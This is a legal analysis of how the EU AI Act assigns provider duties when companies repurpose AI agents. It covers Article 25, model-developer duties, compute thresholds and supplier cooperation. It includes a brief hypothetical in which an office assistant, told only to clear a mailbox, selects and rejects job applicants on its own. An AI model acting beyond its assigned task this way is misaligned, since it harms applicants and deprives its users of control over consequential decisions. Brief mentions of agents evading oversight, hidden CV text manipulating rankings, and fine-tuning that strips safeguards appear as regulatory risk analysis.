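CERRE reaches the same result in a similar case. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that reads a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. CERRE concludes that the new purpose makes the company a provider, even without any technical change to the chat system. The retailer typed its instructions into an existing product instead of building a separate tool, but the rule does not depend on that difference.

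The remaining condition depends on whether the supplier marketed the assistant so broadly that its purpose already included hiring. Under the European Commission's draft, any limits on use should be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials". DLA Piper says the draft effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and that many suppliers openly promote theirs for recruitment and other human resources work.

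The office assistant was probably not high-risk when the supplier sold it. Its pages describe help with mail, calendars and documents, which is narrower than the draft's "generality of contexts and functions", although "documents" could cover almost anything. On this view, the retailer becomes the provider when the high-risk rules start. If the assistant was already high-risk, the supplier should have met the provider's duties before selling it, and the retailer would ordinarily remain a deployer.

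Article 25 refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and the provider classifies the system. If the supplier should have classified its assistant as high-risk but did not, an authority could argue that Article 25 still makes the retailer a provider.

### When nobody decides to repurpose the agent

The retailer made a documented decision. CERRE also considers a case without one, in which a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some also use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

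In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats purely descriptive work on applications, such as converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories, as preparatory and therefore potentially exempt. It treats suitability scores and assessments of how well a candidate matches the job description as high-risk. The comparison of candidates is therefore probably high-risk if it weighs them against the job.

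Summaries are harder to classify. The draft suggests that software that displays an "unaltered employment history" may fall outside the rules, but a summary alters that history by design. A summary that omits a qualification or emphasises a career break can affect who gets an interview, even without recommending anyone.

The draft leaves unclear whether occasional use by staff changes the assistant's purpose. A low threshold would make a great many employers providers, while a high one would let a company rank applicants through dozens of informal requests without becoming responsible for the system. CERRE asks the Commission to address this gradual use specifically. Until it does, a manager's instruction, a shared template or regular use in hiring would be reasonable evidence of a new purpose.

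The Act does not make clear who should document an Article 6(3) exemption when staff repurpose an assistant. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. But if the staff's use of the assistant is exempt, the assistant has not become high-risk, so the employer has not become its provider. The supplier is still the provider, and it may not know that staff are using the assistant on CVs.

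An agent can also carry out a high-risk activity without anyone asking it to. Suppose a manager tells the office assistant to clear the backlog in a shared mailbox that happens to contain job applications. The assistant compares the applicants with the advertisement, invites the strongest to interview and files the rest. It has selected candidates, although neither the supplier nor the retailer assigned it that task.

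CERRE concludes that the change-of-purpose rule is poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that someone deliberately chose how to use the system. The European Commission's draft does not solve the problem, since it covers agentic systems whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", and in these cases nobody intended one.

An authority could argue that the supplier marketed the assistant so broadly that its intended purpose always included selecting applicants, which would make the supplier the provider of a high-risk system from the outset. Or it could argue that the retailer became the provider by changing the assistant's purpose when it learned that the assistant was selecting applicants and let it continue. The second argument is convincing, but it does not cover applicants whom the assistant rejected before anyone noticed.

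### When the change happens in another company's system

The Act's rules are workable when the vendor of a high-risk hiring system swaps the underlying model. The vendor is already the provider, so the only question is whether the swap requires a new conformity assessment under the test in Article 3(23).

The answer is less satisfactory once the retailer has become the provider of its repurposed assistant. If the model developer then installs a new model on its servers, this may well affect how accurately the assistant ranks applicants. Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so read literally, it could make the developer the provider of a hiring tool it does not know exists.

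It makes more sense for the retailer to remain the provider and reassess the assistant, since only the retailer knows how it uses the system. To do that, it must learn of the swap in time, but CERRE finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies in the chain should notify each other of modifications.

Identifying the provider is harder still when one AI system feeds another. In CERRE's hospital case, one vendor's risk scores feed a ward alarm and a system that suggests anaesthetic doses. The vendor had declared its update in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm and the dosing system may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers tested them, and Article 25 does not identify a new provider for either.

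For Annex III uses such as hiring, the European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. This prevents a supplier from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a ranking tool into parts that look harmless. The draft applies the same principle to agentic systems, but it does not specify who the provider of the combined system is, or whether changing one part modifies the whole. The company that connected the parts is the natural candidate for provider because it alone knows how they fit together, but neither the Act nor the draft specifies this.

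The draft is also inconsistent about how far the principle extends. One passage keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are separable from a high-risk system, but another can be read as denying it to any part of an agentic system, even a component that only files CVs by date. The narrower reading of the principle is preferable because the Commission gives no reason why filing becomes more dangerous when an agent does it.

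### Where the official guidance stands

The Commission published its draft three and a half months after the original deadline of 2 February 2026, and the consultation on it closed on 23 July. There was no sign of a final version by early December 2026.

There was also no sign of the guidelines that would address these cases most directly. According to the draft, separate guidance on Article 25 will include examples for each way of becoming a provider. *Article 96*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces Commission plans that include both. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that the AI Office was to develop several sets that year. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets 2027 dates for other guidance,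 including a template for post-market monitoring plans, but no date for either of these sets of guidelines.

### Repurposing outside the high-risk list

One objection to Article 25 is that a company that repurposes a system becomes its provider only if the repurposed system is high-risk. The European Commission describes the Annex III list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, so a use that is not on the list is not high-risk under Annex III, however dangerous it is.

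Annex III does not list paying invoices, which the reseller in the previous section let the office assistant do without approval. According to the draft, Annex III also does not cover a system that assesses only companies for credit, even though a wrong assessment could force a small business to close. DLA Piper reports that the Commission regards premium credit cards and loans for leisure as non-essential services, so a bank that repurposed an agent to decide who gets a premium card might not become its provider under Article 25.

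The objection is correct about the text, but finding a successor provider would achieve little in these cases, mainly because the provider of a system outside the high-risk group has few duties under the AI Act for a successor to take over. A reseller that develops its own version of an agent and sells it under its own name may also already be a provider under the Act's ordinary definition.

The legislators chose this result to avoid burdening most AI systems. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year and can add uses to it. But the list classifies systems mainly by field, such as hiring or education, while much of an agent's risk comes from what it has permission to do. An agent with access to a company's bank account can cause serious losses in a field that isn't on the list. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover some of these agents, including the reseller's installed version.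 The objection still holds for an agent that a company repurposes in-house and uses through a browser.

### Staying below the threshold

Another objection is that companies can choose changes that do not make them providers of high-risk systems. Endal and colleagues describe two companies that have arranged their business with this in mind. One, an IT company, sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It adds instructions and access to customers' documents, and it rules out high-risk uses through its usage policy and technical measures.

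The other, Unique AI, is a Swiss company whose agents help banks and insurers with tasks such as investment research and checks on customers. It regards itself as a distributor for most of its clients, based on a legal opinion. It adds instructions, document search and database queries without altering the language model, and it excludes high-risk uses.

A company that builds agents and offers them under its own name looks like a system provider, whether or not it alters the underlying model. Leaving the model unaltered is therefore a weak reason to classify the company as a distributor. Alteration matters for the separate question of who provides the model, where the Commission uses a threshold based on computing power.

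Excluding high-risk uses is a much better argument. A supplier that has not tested its agent for hiring should tell customers not to use it for hiring. If a bank ignores the exclusion and uses the agent to score borrowers, the bank becomes the provider. But the exclusion has to be genuine, and the IT company's technical limits are better evidence of that than a sentence in its terms of service.

A deploying business cannot avoid the change-of-purpose rule by writing instructions instead of retraining the model, because the rule does not depend on the technical method. Avoidance is easier when a system is already high-risk, because a company can divide a large change into small updates. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether such updates add up to a substantial modification. It warns that this would add to companies' costs, but the cost seems justified for agents that change every week.

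A provider can also classify its own system as exempt, for example by describing it as preparatory. Market surveillance authorities can overturn that classification, but they first have to find out about the system. The registration duty helps them find providers that claim the exemption openly, but not an employer that never considered whether its assistant was a hiring tool.

### The grace period

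Article 111(2), as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives a grace period to high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the rules start. For hiring systems, the rules start on 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. Private companies have no such deadline, so their hiring systems could remain exempt indefinitely if the design stays the same.

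When a company repurposes its agent may therefore matter a great deal. If the retailer's assistant was already ranking applicants in 2026, the retailer can argue that a high-risk system was in service before the deadline. If the retailer repurposes the same assistant in January 2028, the argument fails, because only an ordinary office tool was on the market before the deadline. This gives companies that plan to use an agent for hiring an undesirable incentive to start before December 2027.

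Under the Commission's draft on general-purpose systems, a supplier's vague marketing could mean that its assistant was high-risk from the start. If so, a high-risk system was on the market before the deadline. The supplier and its later customers could then claim the grace period because the supplier had failed to exclude high-risk uses, which would be an even stranger result.

A significant design change ends the exemption, and the provider must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment. The amended Act does not define such a change, and the wording differs from "substantial modification", which can include a new purpose without any change to the design. For an agent, a new model or a new tool that lets it act without approval would probably count as a significant design change. Medical device law had a similar transition, and an EU coordination group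 published a flowchart and examples of significant and minor software changes for it. CERRE recommends that guidance as a model for defining substantial modification, and it would work at least as well for identifying significant design changes during the grace period.

Article 111(2) does not specify who must make the change. If the supplier redesigns the office assistant in 2028, the retailer could lose its exemption through an update it did not request. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the retailer may be unable to refuse the update. Without the exemption, it would need a conformity assessment for its hiring tool before it could lawfully continue to rank applicants.

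## Which duties stay with the developer of the underlying model?

A company that becomes the provider of a repurposed agent takes over the duties for that AI system. The duties for the model inside it normally stay with the company that trained the model, and they have applied since August 2025.

### Where the model ends and the agent begins

The Act treats models separately because a general-purpose model has no single use for which its developer could prepare evidence. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, points out that the Act classifies models and systems by independent criteria. The strictest model rules apply to models that could widely affect the EU market, public safety or fundamental rights. Only the Commission can enforce the model rules, while national authorities supervise most systems.

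The office assistant and its model have different providers. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, applies the same split to a company that modestly fine-tunes another company's model (trains it further on new examples) and sells a customer chatbot built on it under its own brand.

The boundary is often less clear than in this example, partly because the Act defines general-purpose AI models but not AI models in general. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters (the numbers it learns during training), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface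 for inputs and outputs.

On this definition, the retailer's instructions and the assistant's tools and memory belong to the system, because none of them changes the trained parameters. Fine-tuning does change those parameters, so it changes the model. An adapter is harder to classify. It is a small set of extra parameters that a company trains and attaches to a model, but the original parameters stay unchanged and the company can remove the adapter as easily as a plug-in.

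The boundary between an underlying model and the application built on it can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the model's developer because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

EU documents do not always distinguish between a model and a system in the same way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for model developers, treats a model with access to different tools as a different version of that model, so connecting a model to a web browser creates a new version. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, adding the browser changes only the system. Their definition is better for deciding who owes which duty, since a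 supplier knows whether it has retrained anything. The chapter's wider usage makes sense for assessing risk, because a browser lets a model do things it otherwise could not.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

- write technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request;
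- give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information for companies building on the model covers its intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data, as well as the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it. The office assistant's supplier is clearly entitled to this information. The retailer may not be, even after it becomes the provider of its hiring tool, because it never built the model into anything, so it may have to get what it needs through the supplier.

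Article 53 requires the developer to record its test results but does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. A developer could meet all four duties with a model that performs badly as an agent, provided the documentation is accurate.

The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run starts as work on the same model. If the office assistant's developer releases a version with further training, it must update the existing documentation. If the developer replaces the model with one from a new main training run, it needs new documentation.

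Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide either kind of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and may not charge for access. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. An agent supplier that builds on such a model can examine it directly, but has no right under Article 53 to an explanation of the model's limits.

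Under the guidelines, an agent supplier can also become responsible for a model without training anything. If a developer first supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes any use in the EU, a supplier that still builds the model into an agent for the EU market counts as the model's provider.

### Added duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risks. These risks are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. According to the Commission's help-desk answer on agents, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive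 when it does so.

The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold, but under the guidelines it cannot base this argument on safeguards it has added. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risks, and the developer must keep managing them.

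The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many no longer among the most advanced, and urged the Commission to update it.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or a recall, and impose fines with the same maximum as those for high-risk systems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

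### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute (the number of operations used to train it).

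If the model behind the office assistant took 6×10^25 operations to train, a modifier would have to use more than one third of that, or 2×10^25 operations.

| Change to the model or agent | Training compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions, tools or permissions | None | Zero |
| Fine-tuning on a company's own documents | 10^21 | One twenty-thousandth |
| Retraining on a very large scale | More than 2×10^25 | Over the threshold |

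The guidelines' compute formula shows the gap between the second and third rows. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens would therefore take 6×10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it with 10^21 operations would process about 170 million tokens, while reaching the threshold would take about 3.3 trillion.

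In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, eight chips would finish the fine-tuning in about three days, and ten thousand would need about 47 days to reach the threshold.

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would cover modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones.

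Developers often keep their training figures secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is one third of 10^25 (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for other general-purpose models.

These substitutes are often much stricter than the normal rule. For the model in the example, the substitute is one sixth of the real threshold. For a model without systemic risk that took 5×10^24 operations to train, it is one fiftieth. A customer can therefore become a model provider because of the developer's secrecy. The fine-tuning of 10^21 operations would still be well below both substitutes.

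It can also be unclear who modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model remotely, on the developer's servers. Under the guidelines, control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. If the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting parameters, there is a good argument that the developer modified its own model, even though the customer chose the training examples.

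A company that becomes a model provider by modifying an existing model is responsible only for its modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. This limit is harder to apply to a model with systemic risk. The modifier must then also meet the Article 55 duties and notify the Commission, and a test for dangerous capabilities has to examine the whole modified model rather than the change alone.

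This test is separate from the change-of-purpose rule in Article 25. A company that heavily retrains a model can become a model provider even if it has no particular use in mind.

### Who is responsible for smaller changes to the model?

Almost every modification falls below the threshold, and neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for the modified model in that case. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original developer remains responsible unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. This exception covers releasing the model, not an agent built on it.

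The Act does not require modifiers to tell the developer what they have changed. Orrick advises developers to use contracts to require prompt reports of fine-tuning, secure audit rights and limit what customers may change. Such contracts can work when a developer sells access to a model, but a developer that publishes the parameters for anyone to download may never learn who has changed them. If it wants to keep the open-source exemption, it can also impose only limited licence restrictions, although the guidelines allow proportionate ones on safety grounds.

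Orrick's inference goes too far for documentation, since a developer cannot describe training data it has never seen. It is more convincing for systemic risk. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. The safety chapter supports this reading because it calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them through fine-tuning.

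The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications count together. Orrick recommends keeping a running total of the computation used. This is sensible for a supplier that fine-tunes its model every month, but if each round used 10^21 operations, the supplier would need more than 20,000 rounds to pass the threshold in the example.

### Does the developer have to test agents it will never see?

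The safety chapter is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or in another way. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, but its signatories recognise that a model's effects depend on its surroundings. They agree to consider the system architecture and other software into which someone may foreseeably integrate the model, and the computing power available when it runs.

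The chapter's list of possible sources of risk covers much of what makes an agent different from a chatbot. It includes the ability to act autonomously, plan far ahead, use tools and evade human oversight. It also includes access to tools or physical systems, the level of human oversight, interactions with other AI systems, and uses that do not suit the model's abilities.

The most specific requirement is that a developer must test its model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools and surrounding software. It must consider integrations planned for its own model, and also those already in use for similar models if it knows about them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used similarly.

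The chapter requires a developer to test foreseeable types of agent, but not each agent that a customer builds. A developer that knows agent suppliers connect models to mailboxes, browsers and payment systems therefore has to test its model with tools like these. It does not have to obtain the office assistant or run it with the retailer's instructions.

The tests are also limited to systemic risks. Developers must test for four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the chapter gives discrimination as an example. If the same bias affected thousands of hiring tools, it could be widespread enough to count. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and older, weaker models can rank applicants unfairly too. A developer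 could reasonably conclude that the chapter does not require testing for the retailer's problem.

The chapter makes the developer responsible for alignment, meaning that a model behaves as people intend, where a failure could cause large-scale harm. It lists misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control. The developer must also give the AI Office a specification of the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise conflicting instructions and what it should refuse to do.

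The duty to match other integrations covers only those the developer knows about, so a developer might prefer not to find out how customers use its model. The chapter limits this incentive by requiring signatories to research each risk, and it suggests market analysis as one method. Signatories must also report their assumptions about how companies will integrate the model, and update that report when the model's tools or uses change materially.

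The report to the AI Office must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold. An agent supplier would need this information if, for example, the argument assumes that a person approves every payment and the supplier removes that step. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

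It is reasonable not to make developers test every downstream agent, because they lack access to most of them and could not keep up with weekly changes. It is harder to justify developers withholding the assumptions behind their tests from suppliers, because suppliers are the ones who can tell when those assumptions no longer hold.

### Who is responsible inside the developer?

A large company can fail to meet a duty if nobody inside it is assigned to carry it out. Commitment 8 of the safety chapter therefore requires a developer to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The table's right-hand column shows arrangements that are sufficient for a large developer under the chapter.

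| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
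| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, for example |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this commitment, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. It also covers the developer's duties to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people assigned these responsibilities, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

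Separating these roles matters for agents because a head of product who wants customers to connect more tools may also be responsible for the risks those tools create. Someone who isn't responsible for selling the product should check the decision. But Commitment 8 divides responsibility only within the developer. Even if the developer assigns every role correctly, the office assistant's supplier may have nobody responsible for the risks of adding a payment tool.

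### Is training compute a good measure?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is predictability. Before training starts, a company can estimate the compute it will use from the number of chips and hours, and the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. Measuring whether a model's capabilities have changed significantly would take more work and leave more room for dispute. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a similar case for such thresholds in general, arguing that more training compute goes with greater capabilities and potential risks.

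The threshold also spares small firms from a model provider's duties. It is high enough that most fine-tuning and minor changes do not trigger them, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Without it, a ten-person company that fine-tuned a model on its own manuals might need a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and technical documentation.

However, training compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. DLA Piper has seen institutions quickly and materially change what downloadable models can do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, using far less than one third of the original compute. Experiments have also found that a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. New tools, or more computing power while the model runs, can make an agent more capable without further training, and the safety chapter treats both as possible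 reasons to update a risk assessment.

Through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, a company can also produce a capable model that looks small when measured by training compute. The Commission's counting rules exclude the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute.

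The guidelines leave some room for these cases, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. The FAQ presents the threshold more like a fixed rule, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. The guidelines' wording is better because it lets the Commission act when a small modification has a large effect. But a company well below one third has little reason to look for such an effect, and the model rules do not require it to run the tests that would reveal one.

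*(Training) Compute Thresholds* recommends using thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny, not as the only basis for deciding which rules apply. The one-third threshold is adequate for deciding who must document a large retraining. It would be better to decide who must repeat safety tests based on whether the modification weakens the model's safeguards or adds a dangerous capability, however little compute it uses.

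## What must the original agent supplier give the company that takes over?

When the retailer becomes the provider of its hiring assistant, it needs evidence about software it did not build. The agent supplier has most of this evidence and the model developer has the rest. Article 25 of the AI Act entitles the retailer to some of it, but a supplier can avoid the main duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses.

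### What the supplier owes

Under Article 25(2), the supplier stops being the provider of the repurposed copy but must cooperate closely with the new provider. To help the new provider meet its own duties, especially the conformity assessment, the supplier must give it the necessary information and the technical access and other help it can reasonably expect.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrote this paragraph in July. It kept the general duty and listed three things that the supplier must provide where relevant:

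- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and failure modes; and
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The list makes it harder for a supplier to claim that a brochure is enough cooperation. However, it is unclear whether the supplier of an ordinary office assistant, which never had to write high-risk documentation, must now do so. "Making available" suggests handing over existing documents, but these may not be "sufficient to assess compliance". The most reasonable reading is that the supplier must write down what only it knows about the assistant, but need not test it for hiring. The retailer chose that use and has the job descriptions and applications needed for the tests.

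Article 25(2) does not set a deadline for any of this or specify who pays for the supplier's time, which could be a serious cost for a small supplier with hundreds of customers.

### How the supplier can opt out

The supplier does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. The original Act exempted such a supplier from the duty to hand over documentation, so a retailer could argue that the supplier still had to disclose known faults. The July amendment's wording also covers the duty to cooperate, which leaves little room for that argument.

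The exception is badly drafted because it disapplies the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the supplier's role as provider. On a literal reading, a supplier that prohibited high-risk uses would remain a provider of the retailer's hiring tool, while one that said nothing would not. The legislators can hardly have intended that. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, treats the exception as removing only the duty to cooperate, which is the better reading.

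The office assistant's supplier has not opted out, because that requires a clear statement and its pages do not mention recruitment. The supplier will therefore have to help once the high-risk rules apply to the retailer's tool. It might try to add an exclusion when the retailer first asks for documents. Article 25 does not specify when the supplier must make its statement, but a statement made after the customer has repurposed the system should not count, because the customer could not have taken it into account.

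### What counts as a clear exclusion

Article 25 does not prescribe wording, but it makes sense to require the same consistency as the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that broad disclaimers and generic contract terms do not meet the draft's standard. If a supplier's terms prohibit using its assistant for hiring but its sales page shows the assistant shortlisting applicants, the supplier has not clearly specified that hiring is excluded, and it risks having the assistant treated as high-risk from the start.

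Agent suppliers such as Unique AI already use exclusions of this kind. How well an exclusion works depends on its wording and placement, as these invented clauses illustrate.

| Clause | Is it a clear exclusion? |
|---|---|
| "Customers must comply with all applicable laws." | No. A customer can lawfully rank applicants if it meets the provider's duties. |
| "Do not use the assistant to make important decisions about people." | Doubtful. The retailer could reply that its managers make the decisions. |
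| "Do not use the assistant for any purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act", in the terms of service only | Probably, for hiring, if the sales material is consistent with it. It does not cover AI in products such as medical devices. |
| "Do not turn the assistant into a high-risk AI system, for example by ranking job applicants", in the terms, instructions and sales pages | Yes. |

### Written agreements with other suppliers

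Article 25(2) covers only the company that supplied the original system, but Article 25(4) covers everyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process that a high-risk system uses. Each of these suppliers must agree in writing with the high-risk system's provider what information, access and other help the provider will receive. The agreement must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the provider to comply fully with the Act.

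The July amendment added "AI model" to this list. Schnurr had already treated models as components in June, but the new wording makes clear that the developer of the assistant's model is covered. This matters because the retailer may have no right to the information that Article 53 reserves for companies that build a model into their own systems.

Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement. This exempts, for example, a volunteer who publishes a program for reading PDF files, but not the developer of a general-purpose model, even one that anyone can download. The developer could therefore owe a written agreement to a company it has never heard of, although Article 53 may spare it from writing documentation for the same company. A service that costs nothing still needs an open-source licence to be exempt,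 and Schnurr points out that many free web services do not have one.

Agents make this a practical problem because they choose services while they run. If the office assistant looks up an applicant's former employer in a search engine, then on a literal reading the retailer may need a written agreement with the search company. Schnurr considers such agreements infeasible, since the search company may not know that a hiring tool is using its service.

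Schnurr proposes that Article 25(4) should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Information would then pass through existing contracts, from the developer to the agent supplier and then to the retailer. This is more realistic than expecting the retailer's personnel department to identify and negotiate with every company behind its assistant.

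But Article 25(4) does not require the developer to give the agent supplier anything for the retailer's benefit, so the proposed chain works only if their contract requires it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the existing information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers. Relying on private contracts could leave those gaps open, particularly if the developer is much larger than the supplier and sets the terms.

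### Does the opt-out also defeat Article 25(4)?

Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses, so a supplier that has opted out of Article 25(2) might still owe the retailer a written agreement. The July amendment supports this view, because the legislators rewrote both paragraphs and strengthened the exception in Article 25(2) without adding one to Article 25(4).

There is also a good argument against it, which is that the office assistant has become the retailer's high-risk system rather than a part of it. Article 25(2) deals specifically with this situation, and its exception would be almost worthless if Article 25(4) restored the same duties.

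The argument is weaker for a company that builds a separate recruiting tool on someone else's chat system, as in CERRE's example, because the chat system is clearly an input and Article 25(4) fits well. Oddly, a supplier's exclusion would then be effective against a customer that typed instructions into the product but not against one that built a tool on it.

Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses under Article 25(4) as well. A clear exclusion would be evidence that the supplier had not made a contract concerning a high-risk system. It would not protect a supplier that had such a contract and marketed its product for high-risk uses, or that knew of the use and accepted it. This proposal is a sensible compromise, but it has little basis in the text of the law. It also suits large suppliers of general-purpose software, and the series that includes Schnurr's paper received support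 or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

The Commission could adopt the compromise in its planned guidelines on Article 25, although only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until then, a supplier that does not want to be involved in hiring can refuse to sign an agreement. Article 25(4) contains no default terms, so the retailer might still lack the evidence even if it wins the legal argument.

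### What the retailer needs before its conformity assessment

Schnurr proposes what suppliers might share to help a provider meet each of the main requirements for high-risk systems. The proposals are not legal duties but a starting point for discussion. In the office assistant example, they would give the retailer most of what it needs from other companies.

| What the retailer needs | Who has it | What it is for |
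|---|---|---|
| A description of the assistant, including its version, intended purpose, tools and safeguards | Supplier | Technical documentation and risk analysis |
| Risks already identified, measures taken against them and the scope of earlier tests | Supplier and developer | Finding risks that nobody has examined for hiring |
| The type and quality of the training data, known gaps and results of bias tests | Mainly the developer | Data requirements and checks for discrimination |
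| Performance figures, how they vary and what makes them worse | Supplier and developer | Showing suitable accuracy and robustness |
| Known faults and security weaknesses, such as whether hidden text in a CV can change its ranking | Supplier and developer | Choosing safeguards |
| Access to a stable copy of the assistant | Supplier | Testing it on sample applications |
| Logs of what the assistant read and did | Supplier, and the developer for the model | Record-keeping and investigating bad rankings |
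| Notice of new models, tools and security fixes | Supplier and developer | Deciding whether to repeat the assessment |

The retailer has to produce the rest itself, including a risk analysis for hiring, arrangements for human oversight and a quality management system. It must also test how well the assistant ranks applicants for its jobs, because no one else has. Schnurr notes that a provider can in principle test independently how the finished system performs. The retailer can discover without the supplier's figures that the assistant marks down applicants with career breaks, though those figures would help explain why.

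The training data is a harder problem, since the retailer cannot find out by testing how the developer collected it or checked it for errors. The Act also requires a provider to keep any logs that are under its control, but a company that uses a model over the internet usually cannot see the logs on the developer's servers.

The agreement must also specify who starts each exchange of information. The supplier should tell the retailer about a new model without being asked, because the retailer cannot ask about a change it doesn't know about. The retailer should ask about matters specific to its own use, such as how reliably the assistant reads CVs in Polish.

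Schnurr would limit these requests to information the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the provider could ask about it. The retailer could therefore ask detailed questions about the model but few about the assistant's calendar connection.

### What trade secrets block

Paragraph 5 of the amended *Article 25* protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3, which is strange because paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and requires no disclosure, while paragraph 4, which does require it, is left out. The omission probably makes little difference, because Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends similar protection to companies that supply inputs, and ordinary trade secrets law still applies.

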